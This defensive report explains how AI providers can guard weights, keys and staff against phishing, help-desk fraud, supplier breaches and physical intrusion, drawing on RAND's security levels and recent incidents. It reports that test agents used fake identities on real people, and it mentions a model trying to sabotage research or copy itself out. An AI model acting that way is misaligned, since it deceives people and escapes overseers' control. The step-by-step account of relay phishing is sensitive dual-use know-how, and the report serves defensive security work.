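# Protecting AI providers against social engineering and physical intrusion

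## What AI providers must protect, and from whom

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and offers it to others. Like any technology company, it defends its computers against intruders who exploit software flaws. But intruders can also use social engineering or physical tampering, neither of which requires a software flaw. Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating people into giving access, information or help. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which a message tricks the recipient into giving up a login or running malicious software. Physical tampering means interfering with the equipment itself, for instance by stealing a drive, plugging a device into a computer or altering a machine before it reaches its owner.

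Suppose a provider keeps every server patched, encrypts its disks, and requires staff to sign in with a password and a code from their phones. An attacker can still get in by calling the IT help desk, posing as an engineer who has lost her phone, and persuading the technician to reset her password and register a new phone. The sign-in system then admits the attacker because the password and code are both correct. If the technician refuses, the attacker can pay an evening cleaner to swap the charging cable on the engineer's desk for one with a chip inside. When she unlocks her laptop the next morning, the chip enters commands under her name. Encryption does not prevent this because she has already unlocked the disk.

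Such cables are sold openly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), puts the price at $180 and gives real cases of both social engineering and physical intrusion. The intruder who breached Uber in 2022 used targeted phishing and talked his way past an authentication app. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what a user types, on computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

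### The assets and the harm to each

A provider holds seven kinds of asset that such an attacker might go after, and the harm differs from one to the next.

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the harm is theft. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copy cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) on RAND's 2024 estimate, and a thief can run it without the provider's monitoring or restrictions.
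- Signing and encryption keys are tiny files, and whoever steals one inherits its powers. An encryption key opens encrypted weights. A signing key lets the thief issue software or login tokens that other machines accept as genuine. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, intruders used a key of this sort to forge tokens and enter the accounts of dozens of organisations.
- Research methods lose their value through disclosure, and disclosure needs no file at all. Experts told Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call.
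- Training runs are open to sabotage. An attacker might slip in poisoned data that leaves a hidden flaw in the finished model, or damage the machines partway through.
- Customer data includes the prompts, documents and records that clients hand over, and the harm is exposure. Attackers who entered the US retailer Target by way of its heating and air-conditioning contractor exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.
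- Sites can suffer destruction or seizure. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND thought foreign military attacks on frontier models conceivable if the models gain strategic importance.
- Staff face coercion and violence. RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them, and that attackers can threaten friends and family too. The harm to the person is real whether or not the attacker ever obtains a file.

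RAND's 2024 report covers only the first of these: the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It focuses on weights partly because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research in one object, and partly because that object is large (terabytes for a frontier model) and so easier to monitor than an idea in an engineer's head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the framework to research methods. A provider that applies the framework to customer data or staff safety is reasoning by analogy.

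### RAND's attack vectors, attacker grades and security levels

The 2024 framework begins with a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. A vector here is a technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a real operation usually chains several. RAND's researchers looked for evidence that someone had used each candidate against a real system. When they found none, they kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

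Social engineering is one of the 38 vectors, listed with password guessing under the compromise of existing credentials. But the same tricks recur in other categories. For example, an intruder may talk their way into a server room. Unauthorised physical access is a separate category with seven vectors, ranging from planting a USB stick in a car park to a military takeover. Human intelligence, which means recruiting or pressuring people, has five, including bribery, extortion and placing an agent as a job candidate. Together with social engineering, these make thirteen vectors, about a third of the list. Eavesdropping and the capture of emanations (signals that equipment gives off) are two more, listed under another heading. Some supply-chain attacks also involve handling equipment before delivery.

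RAND sorts attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each grade has a matching security level.

| Attacker grade | Resources for one operation | Typical actors | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
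| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but existing access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 |
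| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, so a provider at SL3 has also implemented everything in SL1 and SL2. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level is meant to stop, or most of their operations. For SL5, RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

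SL2 leaves insiders (employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access, or whose access others exploit) out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A provider that stops at SL2 therefore has little protection against a bribed employee. Strength in one of the scheme's categories does not make up for weakness in another, so excellent patching does not compensate for an unlocked server room.

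RAND used expert estimates to decide which safeguards belong at which level. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each grade was to carry out each type of attack against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then placed each safeguard in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it stops, subject to further rounds of expert comment.

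These scores are informed opinion, not measured rates. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the published figures as a conceptual centre of opinion rather than a strict average. Expert opinions were close on purely digital attacks but varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, so the estimates are least settled for most of the attacks this report covers. RAND also warns that the estimates may be too low, because many state operations never become public.

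Each score also describes a single attempt, and attackers repeat attacks that take little money or effort. To take an invented figure, if a deceptive phone call had a one-in-ten chance of working, the probability that at least one of twenty independent calls would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A modest score for such an attack should therefore not reassure a provider.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used the framework in 2026, reprinting its five grades unchanged. The experts they consulted rated social engineering as feasible for attackers at every grade, including amateurs. The experts explained that it succeeds mainly through the defender's human and procedural failures, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

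The definition of the lowest grade may be more out of date than the others. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The study compared AI agents with humans in cyber operations, so it isn't direct evidence about impersonation or break-ins, but it suggests that a person with a few days and $1,000 can now do more than the 2024 definition assumed. A provider that defends only against amateurs should probably plan for more capable ones.

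### The draft standard for SL5

RAND offered its security levels as benchmarks to inform security teams, not as a standard. A separate group has begun writing a standard for the highest level and published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) in March 2026. Its six authors form the core of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that also draws on about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from frontier laboratories. The acknowledgements list the heads of security at OpenAI and several Anthropic staff, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

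The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and backed by state infrastructure. It is mainly meant for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. At that point, it argues, a model's value comes more from research inside the company than from serving customers, and rival states have strong reasons to steal the model or stop its owner from using it. Because rivals might sabotage this work, the draft aims to protect the integrity and availability of models, research, inputs and outputs as well as their secrecy. It also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider threat, although this version contains no measures specific to that danger.

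The SL5 draft is preliminary, and its authors expect to revise it significantly. They concentrated on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, because they want a laboratory to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. They leave open, among other questions, whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement. The draft has a chapter of facility requirements, but physical security has no working group of its own. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists groups for machine, network, software, supply-chain and personnel security, and the draft names the same five.

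### Why a small provider and a frontier laboratory need different levels

The right security level depends on what a provider holds and who would want it. For example, a firm of ten people might adapt an openly published model and rent its computing from a cloud company. The base model is already public, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of such a model, so the firm's remaining concerns are customer data, keys, staff accounts and whatever it added itself. Its most likely attackers are opportunists who try everyone, so SL2 is a sensible first target, with some added protection against insiders, whom SL2 does not cover. The cloud company already guards the data centre, but only the firm can stop its own staff from resetting a password for a stranger.

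Size alone is a poor guide, however. Attackers can get into a frontier laboratory through a small contractor that stores its weights or maintains the machines that run them. From SL3 upwards, RAND expects suppliers to be about as secure as the organisation they serve.

A frontier laboratory holds things that a state might spend years trying to get, which suggests it needs SL4 and eventually SL5. Those levels cost a lot of money and also restrict who may work with a model, from where and with which devices. The case for adopting them is also less settled. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

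A company also doesn't need the same security level for all its assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an organisation that pursues level 4 for its weights but keeps its research methods at level 2, because it judges the weights more likely to be attacked. RAND generally advises finishing one level properly before paying for the next. A laboratory that expects to need SL4 or SL5 within a few years cannot follow this advice strictly. Secure buildings and specialised hardware take longer than that to plan and obtain, so it has to start on them while still completing the lower levels.

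## How attackers deceive staff, suppliers and outside contacts

At any security level, some of the people who could help an attacker are outside the provider's control. A think tank analyst may have the provider's unpublished plans in her mailbox, and a supplier may hold the provider's customer list. Attackers deceive these people much as they deceive the provider's own staff.

A typical attack has six stages. The attacker chooses a target, collects personal details, invents a plausible reason for contact, builds trust or urgency, gets the target to do something, and uses the access gained. Interrupting any stage can stop the attack, but some stages are much more visible to defenders than others.

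An espionage campaign illustrates most of these stages. In July 2026, a group posed as prominent experts to steal logins from people who work on US AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the group, which the email-security company tracks as TA419 and considers aligned with China.

### Choosing a target and collecting details

An attacker needs a target who has access to the desired information and a reason to answer strangers. TA419's July emails went to fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The targets included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Such people answer strangers as part of their job, as do many AI researchers.

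Most of the details an attacker needs are public. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* on a different group reports that almost all the recipients' email addresses appeared to be public. The attacker also has to work out who the target would be pleased to hear from. TA419 impersonated Lynne Parker, who used to help lead the White House's science and technology office, and then the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026).

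A provider can rarely detect attackers gathering information about its staff, because a spy reading its staff page looks like any other visitor. It can make the page less useful to them by leaving out the people who administer the model weights or can reset accounts, but this doesn't protect researchers who publish papers under their own names.

A provider can also watch for new web domains that resemble its own name. TA419 occasionally registered domains that imitated an organization's name, including two misspellings of the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank. But Help Net Security reports that the group typically named its phishing domains after file-sharing sites and cloud services, which this monitoring would miss.

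### Inventing a reason for contact and building trust

TA419 invited its July targets to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains. In February 2026 it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". People were arguing about the US military's use of Anthropic's models at the time, so an analyst could reasonably expect such a request.

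These first emails contained no malicious links, so a filter that scans links and attachments had nothing to detect. The attackers sent a link only to targets who replied. By then, the targets were already corresponding with someone they thought they knew of, and would probably examine the link less carefully.

Other attackers frighten people into acting quickly. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that emailed people about a supposed review of their conduct at work. One attached PDF was titled "Disciplinary Action – Employee Device Handling Case" and contained a link that supposedly led to the case materials. Someone who believes she faces disciplinary action wants to see the file at once and may be too embarrassed to ask a colleague about it.

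At this stage the target can see more than the provider's security team can, and her most useful step is to check the story through a different channel. Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, received one of the emails in Parker's name and told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and realised that he was dealing with an impostor. Proofpoint also advises confirming an unexpected email through another channel before acting on it, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*.

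A provider can make this check easier by telling staff in advance how it handles sensitive matters, for example that a disciplinary case always begins with a meeting and never with an emailed link. It can also publish a contact point where outsiders can ask whether an employee really wrote to them. The think-tank analyst would have needed such a contact point, since Anthropic's internal rules and filters did not cover her mailbox.

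Besides sending deceptive emails, attackers call help desks while pretending to be employees, apply for jobs under false identities and approach staff in person.

### Getting the target to act

An attacker may want the target to send a payment, a file or a password, or to open an attachment. TA419 wanted a working login to the target's Microsoft account and used adversary-in-the-middle phishing. Help Net Security's account gives enough detail to reconstruct the steps.

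1. The target follows a shortened link and sees what looks like the loading screen of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. Behind it runs a test for human visitors, which probably also keeps automated security scanners away from the next page.
2. A second site shows a OneDrive folder with relevant-looking documents. Clicking on one opens what appears to be a separate Chrome login window. In fact it is a drawing inside the web page, and so is any web address shown at its top.
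3. The target types her password. The attackers' software passes it to Microsoft's real servers, which ask for a one-time code. She enters the code and the software passes that on too.
4. Microsoft's servers accept the login and issue a session cookie, a small piece of data that tells them this browser has already signed in. The software is designed to keep the cookie, so the attackers can use the account without needing the password or code again.

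The software also accepts the "Keep me signed in" prompt for the victim and gives the attackers a live view of the session. According to Help Net Security, the sign-in would also pass conditional access checks, the extra rules a company uses to decide which sign-ins to allow. An organisation that has trained its staff to use one-time codes is still exposed to this attack. For likely targets, Proofpoint recommends passkeys, a phishing-resistant form of sign-in that works only with the genuine site.

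An alert employee can expose a fake login window drawn inside a web page by trying to drag it past the edge of the browser, because the window cannot leave the page. Few people will think of this while waiting for a document to open, so it is a poor substitute for a login that the fake site cannot relay.

Blocking the attackers' servers is also difficult. TA419 hid them behind Cloudflare, whose network delivers many legitimate websites, so an AI provider that blocked Cloudflare's addresses would cut its staff off from much of the web.

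### Using the access gained

Defenders can see the most at the last stage, when the attacker is already inside. Microsoft (2026) traced one intrusion that began with an unusual sign-in from a device the victim's organisation did not manage. The intruder first opened the pages that list a user's sign-ins and available applications, then opened several management tools, including one for approvals, and then searched the organisation's file stores for sensitive documents. Each step left a record. Employees rarely look through their own list of applications and then hundreds of files from a new device, so the combination is a better warning sign than any single event.

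Stolen sessions can also produce sign-ins at regular intervals. In another group's attacks, Microsoft saw automatic sign-ins about every 30 minutes, which kept the sessions alive until defenders revoked them. If the attackers had no other way to stay in, the stolen tokens stopped working after around 30 days, but an intruder could read a researcher's email for that long. A provider that suspects this kind of theft should revoke the account's active sessions as well as reset the password.

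There is no public evidence that TA419 got this far in its AI policy campaign. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, citing Proofpoint, says analysts had found no confirmed break-in or data leak, but the full scale of the activity might be larger. This does not show that every target resisted, because Proofpoint cannot see everything that happens in other organisations' accounts.

Proofpoint based its attribution to a China-aligned group on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets, which matches Chinese intelligence priorities. Beijing has long denied conducting cyberespionage. Proofpoint thought the targeting suggested an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". ITPro reports that the group has pursued think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan since at least April 2025. In the February email,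 the attackers used Anthropic's name as a disguise to target someone else's account.

### The 2024 emails to OpenAI staff

Two years earlier, attackers had targeted a provider's own employees. In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed a small number of OpenAI staff, at both corporate and personal addresses, to ask for help with a problem described in an attachment, "some problems.zip". According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), opening the file inside would have displayed a document listing apparent ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st in the background. This program lets an outsider control the computer, take screenshots and copy files. The email was plausible because a company with millions of users receives many genuine requests for help.

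Proofpoint had described the same attack in May 2024 without naming the company. It counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently directly connected to one leading US AI organisation. The two accounts give the same month, attachment name, malware and group, which Proofpoint tracks as UNK_SweetSpecter. OpenAI also credits Proofpoint for the picture of the email in its own account. The accounts almost certainly describe one campaign, which should appear only once in any count of attacks on AI companies.

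OpenAI says its existing controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. Its original threat report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), describes the phishing of both personal and corporate addresses as unsuccessful. However, OpenAI does not explain what protected the personal accounts, and a company's mail filter normally does not cover employees' private inboxes. A provider can reduce this risk by blocking private computers from its internal systems, so that an infected home computer is less useful to an attacker.

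The corporate filters had a fairly easy task because the shortcut file that started the infection was nearly identical to a sample already published by Cisco Talos, a security research group, and Proofpoint did not consider the malware technically sophisticated. An opening email like TA419's, with no attachment or malicious link, would have been much harder for the same filters to catch. OpenAI also learned of the campaign from an outside tip, which let its security team contact the employees concerned. A provider that has no regular contact with other companies' security teams may learn of such a campaign late or not at all.

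The evidence linking the emails to China is limited. Cisco Talos had linked the malware to Chinese-speaking operators, and Proofpoint found matching language traces in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further evidence for the attribution. Proofpoint judged that the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but said it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary" based on an assessment from a source it described as credible.

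### Reaching a provider's customers through a supplier

An attacker who cannot deceive a provider's staff can try to deceive the staff of its suppliers. Mixpanel, an analytics firm, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's customers manage their access to its models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

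The breach began with a fraudulent text message (smishing), according to a Mixpanel statement reported in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives no cause. Neither account explains whether the message led to the export through a stolen login, an infected phone or something else. The breach therefore supports a general warning about fraudulent texts sent to suppliers' staff, but it doesn't show which safeguard would have stopped it.

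OpenAI says the export may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, operating systems and browsers, referring websites, and account or organisation IDs. It says the export did not include conversations, passwords, payment details or the keys that customers' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. In December OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the same website.

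An attacker can use a list like this to write to a customer by name, mention the right organisation and quote a genuine account number. OpenAI warned its users to expect credible-looking phishing and reminded them that it never requests passwords, keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. Attackers already impersonate AI companies. Over three days in April 2026, Microsoft (2026) observed emails that posed as messages from Anthropic's services and used supposed account matters to trick recipients into giving up logins and access tokens.

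OpenAI could not have seen the text message that reached Mixpanel, but it could have limited the damage by sending the analytics firm less identifying data. A tool that counts page visits can usually work with random numbers instead of names and email addresses, and random numbers are far less useful to a thief. The 16 days between discovery and handover also matter, because customers cannot watch for follow-up messages until someone tells them about the leak. A provider can write a shorter deadline into its contracts. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

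An attacker who compromises a software supplier can get closer to a provider's own secrets. On 31 March 2026 an automated process at OpenAI downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library that attackers had compromised. The process had access to the certificate that marks OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not obtain the certificate, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence that they had reached user data.

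OpenAI traced its exposure to a configuration error. The process accepted whatever version carried a movable label, rather than requiring one exact version, and did not wait before using a new release. The attackers did not need to trick anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI does not say how they took over the library, so the case is evidence of the risk from software suppliers, but not of deception in particular.

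### What AI changes

Language models can help attackers at several of the six stages. They can summarise a target's publications, suggest a pretext, write fluent messages in a language the attacker doesn't speak, and keep up a correspondence. In 2024 OpenAI found that SweetSpecter had asked ChatGPT which themes would interest government employees, which attachment names would avoid blocking, and how to vary a job recruitment message. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group no capability it could not have got from public resources.

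By September 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing a broader effect, based on cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used Claude models. Its threat report covers how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of their work. Anthropic argues that the danger is greater across the whole course of an attack than in the mass production of software exploits, because attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Both companies were reporting on misuse of their own products, so their evidence would leave out attackers who used other models or escaped notice.

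Attackers can reach many people without a language model. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft (2026) recorded one automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That averages fewer than two people per organisation, so a typical target organisation would have seen one or two odd emails and no pattern. AI could let attackers research each person individually at that scale. TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people in July, perhaps partly because each approach took careful preparation. If software can do that preparation, a provider should expect well-informed messages to junior staff and contractors as well as to its best-known researchers.

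Poor spelling and awkward phrasing also become less useful as warning signs. Checking a request through another channel still works, but an incoming call is weaker confirmation when attackers can clone voices, using AI to imitate a particular person's speech. If an employee receives a suspicious email and then a call in her manager's voice to confirm it, the attacker may have sent the email and made the call. She should hang up and ring the manager on the number in the company directory.

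AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) may also deceive people without a human attacker directing each message. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in its tests had used fake identities on real people. AI providers also test agents, so they too should control whether a test agent can message anyone outside the test.

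None of these cases shows how much more often AI-written messages succeed than human-written ones. Investigators hear mainly about attacks that someone noticed, and they seldom know how many similar attempts failed. Measuring the difference takes a controlled trial that sends both kinds of message to comparable groups and counts the results. A trial of cloned voices would need to do the same with phone calls, because asking listeners whether a recording sounds real would not show whether they would hand over a password.

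Most trials count only clicks, which come early in an attack, so their results don't measure how many attacks would succeed. Suppose a provider sends test emails to two groups of 200 employees, and 20 people click on the AI-written version and 10 on the human-written one. If every employee signs in with a passkey, a fake login page like TA419's would capture no usable session from either group. If employees use one-time codes, a single person who clicks and completes the login is enough for a compromise, even in the group with fewer clicks.

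## Sign-in, account recovery and staff training

A password and a one-time code both remain valid when an employee types them into the wrong site. If an engineer enters them on a fake copy of her company's login page, the attacker's software can pass both to the real server before the code expires, as TA419's did with Microsoft logins. The server receives the correct password and code, and nothing in either shows that they came through the attacker.

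A one-time code still has some value, because an attacker who records it cannot reuse it later. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this replay resistance and treats phishing resistance as a separate property. Its guidelines do not count any method as phishing-resistant if the user types in a code, because typing does not tie the code to a particular session.

### How a security key or passkey stops the relay

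A FIDO2 security key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey is the same kind of credential, usually stored on the phone or laptop itself. Both use a web standard called WebAuthn.

1. Registration. The engineer visits her company's genuine login site, and her key generates two linked numbers. The private one stays with her, and the server stores the public one. The credential also carries the name of the site that registered it.
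2. Challenge. Each time she signs in, the server sends a new random number.
3. Binding to the site's address. The browser checks which site is asking. According to W3C's *Web Authentication*, the text of the standard, only addresses belonging to the site that registered a credential can use it.
4. Signature. The engineer touches the key or unlocks her phone. The key uses the private number to sign the challenge together with data identifying the site. The server checks the signature with the public number and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

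An attacker positioned between the user and the real server can use software to fetch a real challenge and show it on a fake page. But the browser has no credential for the fake page's address, so it cannot sign the challenge. Gupta describes a second barrier in *WebAuthn Level 3*. The signature also covers the address of the page that requested it, so if a faulty browser did sign for the fake page, the real server would find the wrong address and reject the result.

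NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires the protection to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in, so an engineer does not have to notice the phishing attempt.

The address check depends on the provider's control of its addresses. The third version of the standard became final on 25 August 2026. It lets one passkey work across several related domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. A provider that uses this feature should list only domains that it guards as closely as the login page, and should leave out any old marketing site that nobody maintains.

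A very capable attacker might also obtain a fraudulent certificate for the provider's real domain, so that a browser accepts the attacker's server as genuine. NIST therefore considers another method, channel binding, more secure. It also ties the signature to the encrypted connection, so a signature made on one connection won't work on another. US government smart cards use this method. The difference matters little to a small firm, but a laboratory that expects state attackers should consider channel binding for its administrators.

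Synchronisation services can also copy some passkeys to a user's other devices. This is convenient when she buys a new phone, but it gives attackers another target, her account with the service. A provider can require administrators to use hardware keys that do not allow copying. When someone registers a key, the server can request an attestation, a signed statement of the key's type, and reject types the provider does not allow.

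### What phishing-resistant sign-in leaves open

A passkey protects the sign-in, but an attacker can also steal the session cookie that the server issues afterwards. A passkey would have blocked TA419's fake login page, but malware on the engineer's laptop can still copy the cookie. Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving help desks, has used two such programs, Raccoon Stealer and VIDAR, according to the FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with agencies in the US, Canada, Australia and the UK.

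NIST accepts browser cookies as short-term secrets for keeping a session going, but not as proof of identity. A provider can apply the same idea by ending sessions quickly on sensitive systems, accepting sessions only from company-managed devices, and requiring users to touch their security key again before they export weights or change a security setting.

Malware on a laptop doesn't need to copy the cookie if it can act inside the open session. A key that requires a touch for every sign-in makes it harder for malware to start new sessions unnoticed, but it doesn't protect a session that is already open. Scattered Spider gets a similar result without malware by posing as IT staff and persuading employees to run commercial remote-access tools. The employee signs in with her passkey as usual while the attacker watches or takes over the screen. The FBI and its partners recommend letting only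 approved programs run, which would stop her from starting an unapproved tool even if the caller had convinced her to.

Employees can also give away access on the genuine site. Suppose an app that offers to summarise meetings asks a researcher for permission to read her email and files. She signs in with her passkey and clicks "Allow", and the service issues the app an access token. The passkey doesn't prevent this because the site is real, and the token may keep working after she resets her password. The simplest defence is to let only administrators approve new apps, and to have them review the approvals staff gave before this rule existed. NIST also warns of a related attack, in which someone tricks a user into entering or handing over a binding code, which links a new sign-in device to the user's account.

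Weaker fallback methods can undo most of the benefit. An attacker can use a fake page to tell the engineer that her passkey is temporarily unavailable and invite her to use a texted code instead. If the real server accepts texted codes, he can relay hers. He may not need the fake page. Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number to a SIM card it controls, and has sent employees repeated sign-in prompts until they pressed "Accept". Codes and calls over the public phone network are the only method that NIST formally restricts. An organisation that keeps using them must offer users an alternative, explain the risk and plan a replacement.

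An account is about as secure as the weakest sign-in method the server accepts. A provider that buys everyone a security key but still accepts text-message codes improves convenience more than security. It should switch off the old methods for staff, which requires a plan for lost keys.

### The help desk as part of the login system

A help-desk agent who can replace an engineer's key controls access to her account as much as the key does. Attackers know this, and the advisory on Scattered Spider describes an attack spread over several phone calls. The advisory was first published in November 2023 and updated in July 2025 with findings from FBI investigations as recent as that June.

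The callers first find out what the company requires for a password reset. They then ring employees and the help desk to collect those details for one chosen person, adding what they can find on social media, in leaked databases and through commercial intelligence tools. Once they know the answers to the questions an agent will ask, they call posing as the employee and ask the agent to reset the password or move the second sign-in factor to a new phone.

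An attacker's early calls give the help desk a chance to detect the attack. Most callers who ask how resets work and then hang up are probably confused employees. But if the help desk logs these calls, it can notice three in one afternoon about the same engineer and warn her before another call comes in.

Once inside, the group registers its own sign-in devices and searches for source code, stored passwords and code-signing certificates, all of which an AI provider has. Its members also read company chat and email to see whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, and they frequently join the calls where staff discuss how to remove them. An incident team should therefore meet on a system that does not depend on the company's normal accounts, and should check who is on the call.

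The agencies recommend FIDO/WebAuthn sign-in, controls on software and closer monitoring of suspicious logins. They give no procedure for resets, and instead refer readers to *Incidents impacting retailers* (Ellison and Whitehouse, 2025), a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The post urges organisations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before a reset, especially staff with high-level access. The two officials wrote it soon after attacks on Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods, and could not yet say whether the attacks were connected. Their advice is sensible, but it leaves each company to work out the steps.

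### What Clorox alleges against Cognizant

In July 2025 the US consumer-goods company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an intrusion in August 2023. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) reports Clorox's allegation that an attacker rang the help desk several times and obtained new passwords without answering any identity questions. Clorox also alleges that agents reset the second sign-in factor and changed the phone number that received text codes. According to CPO Magazine, the caller allegedly explained the failing second factor by claiming to be "on an old phone".

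Clorox puts the damage at about $380 million, including more than $49 million for repairs and hundreds of millions in lost business. Cognizant rejects the accusation, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. That ruling does not establish that the remaining allegations are true. SecurityWeek notes that no one has confirmed the widely reported link to Scattered Spider.

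Clorox says it told the agents to send callers to a self-service tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, agents under the procedure had to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name, reset the password, and then send confirmation emails to the employee and the manager.

An attacker who prepares the way Scattered Spider does could probably answer both questions. A manager's name is often on a professional networking site, and an earlier call might yield the username. The employee's confirmation email goes to a company mailbox, where the attacker may now be able to delete it. The manager's copy is more useful, but it arrives after the reset. An agent could therefore follow every step and still let the attacker in.

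### A safer reset procedure

Account recovery works best when it doesn't involve the help desk. If every employee registers two security keys on their first day and keeps one at home, anyone who loses the other can sign in with the spare and cancel the lost key themselves. The procedure below is for people who have lost both.

1. Identity proof. The agent ignores anything a stranger could look up or buy, such as an employee number, a birthday or a manager's name. The employee comes to an office with photo identification, or proves that she still controls something she registered earlier, such as a company laptop.
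2. Call-back. The agent ends the call and rings the employee on the number in the personnel record, provided that nobody has changed it recently. A number supplied by the caller is no use. A stolen phone number can defeat this check, so the agent never relies on it alone.
3. Manager confirmation. The agent finds the manager in the company directory, and the manager speaks to the employee before agreeing. Administrators' accounts also need the consent of someone in security, a form of two-person approval.
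4. Delay. The old credentials stop working at once, but the new ones do not start for a set period, perhaps an hour for an ordinary account and a day for an administrator's.
5. Alert. When the delay begins, the system writes to the manager and to every device and address on file for the employee, including a private one. The message contains a way to stop the reset.
6. Limited access. For the next few days the new credentials open email and calendars, but not model weights, source code, signing keys or security settings. The employee can end the restriction early by appearing in person.

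The steps help most when they fail for different reasons. Three questions drawn from the same personnel database amount to one check, because a single leak would give an attacker all the answers. An attacker who has taken over the engineer's phone number can pass the call-back, but he still has to fool her manager and then wait out the delay while her laptop displays a warning. Both the delay and the alert are needed so that she learns of the attempt while she can still stop it.

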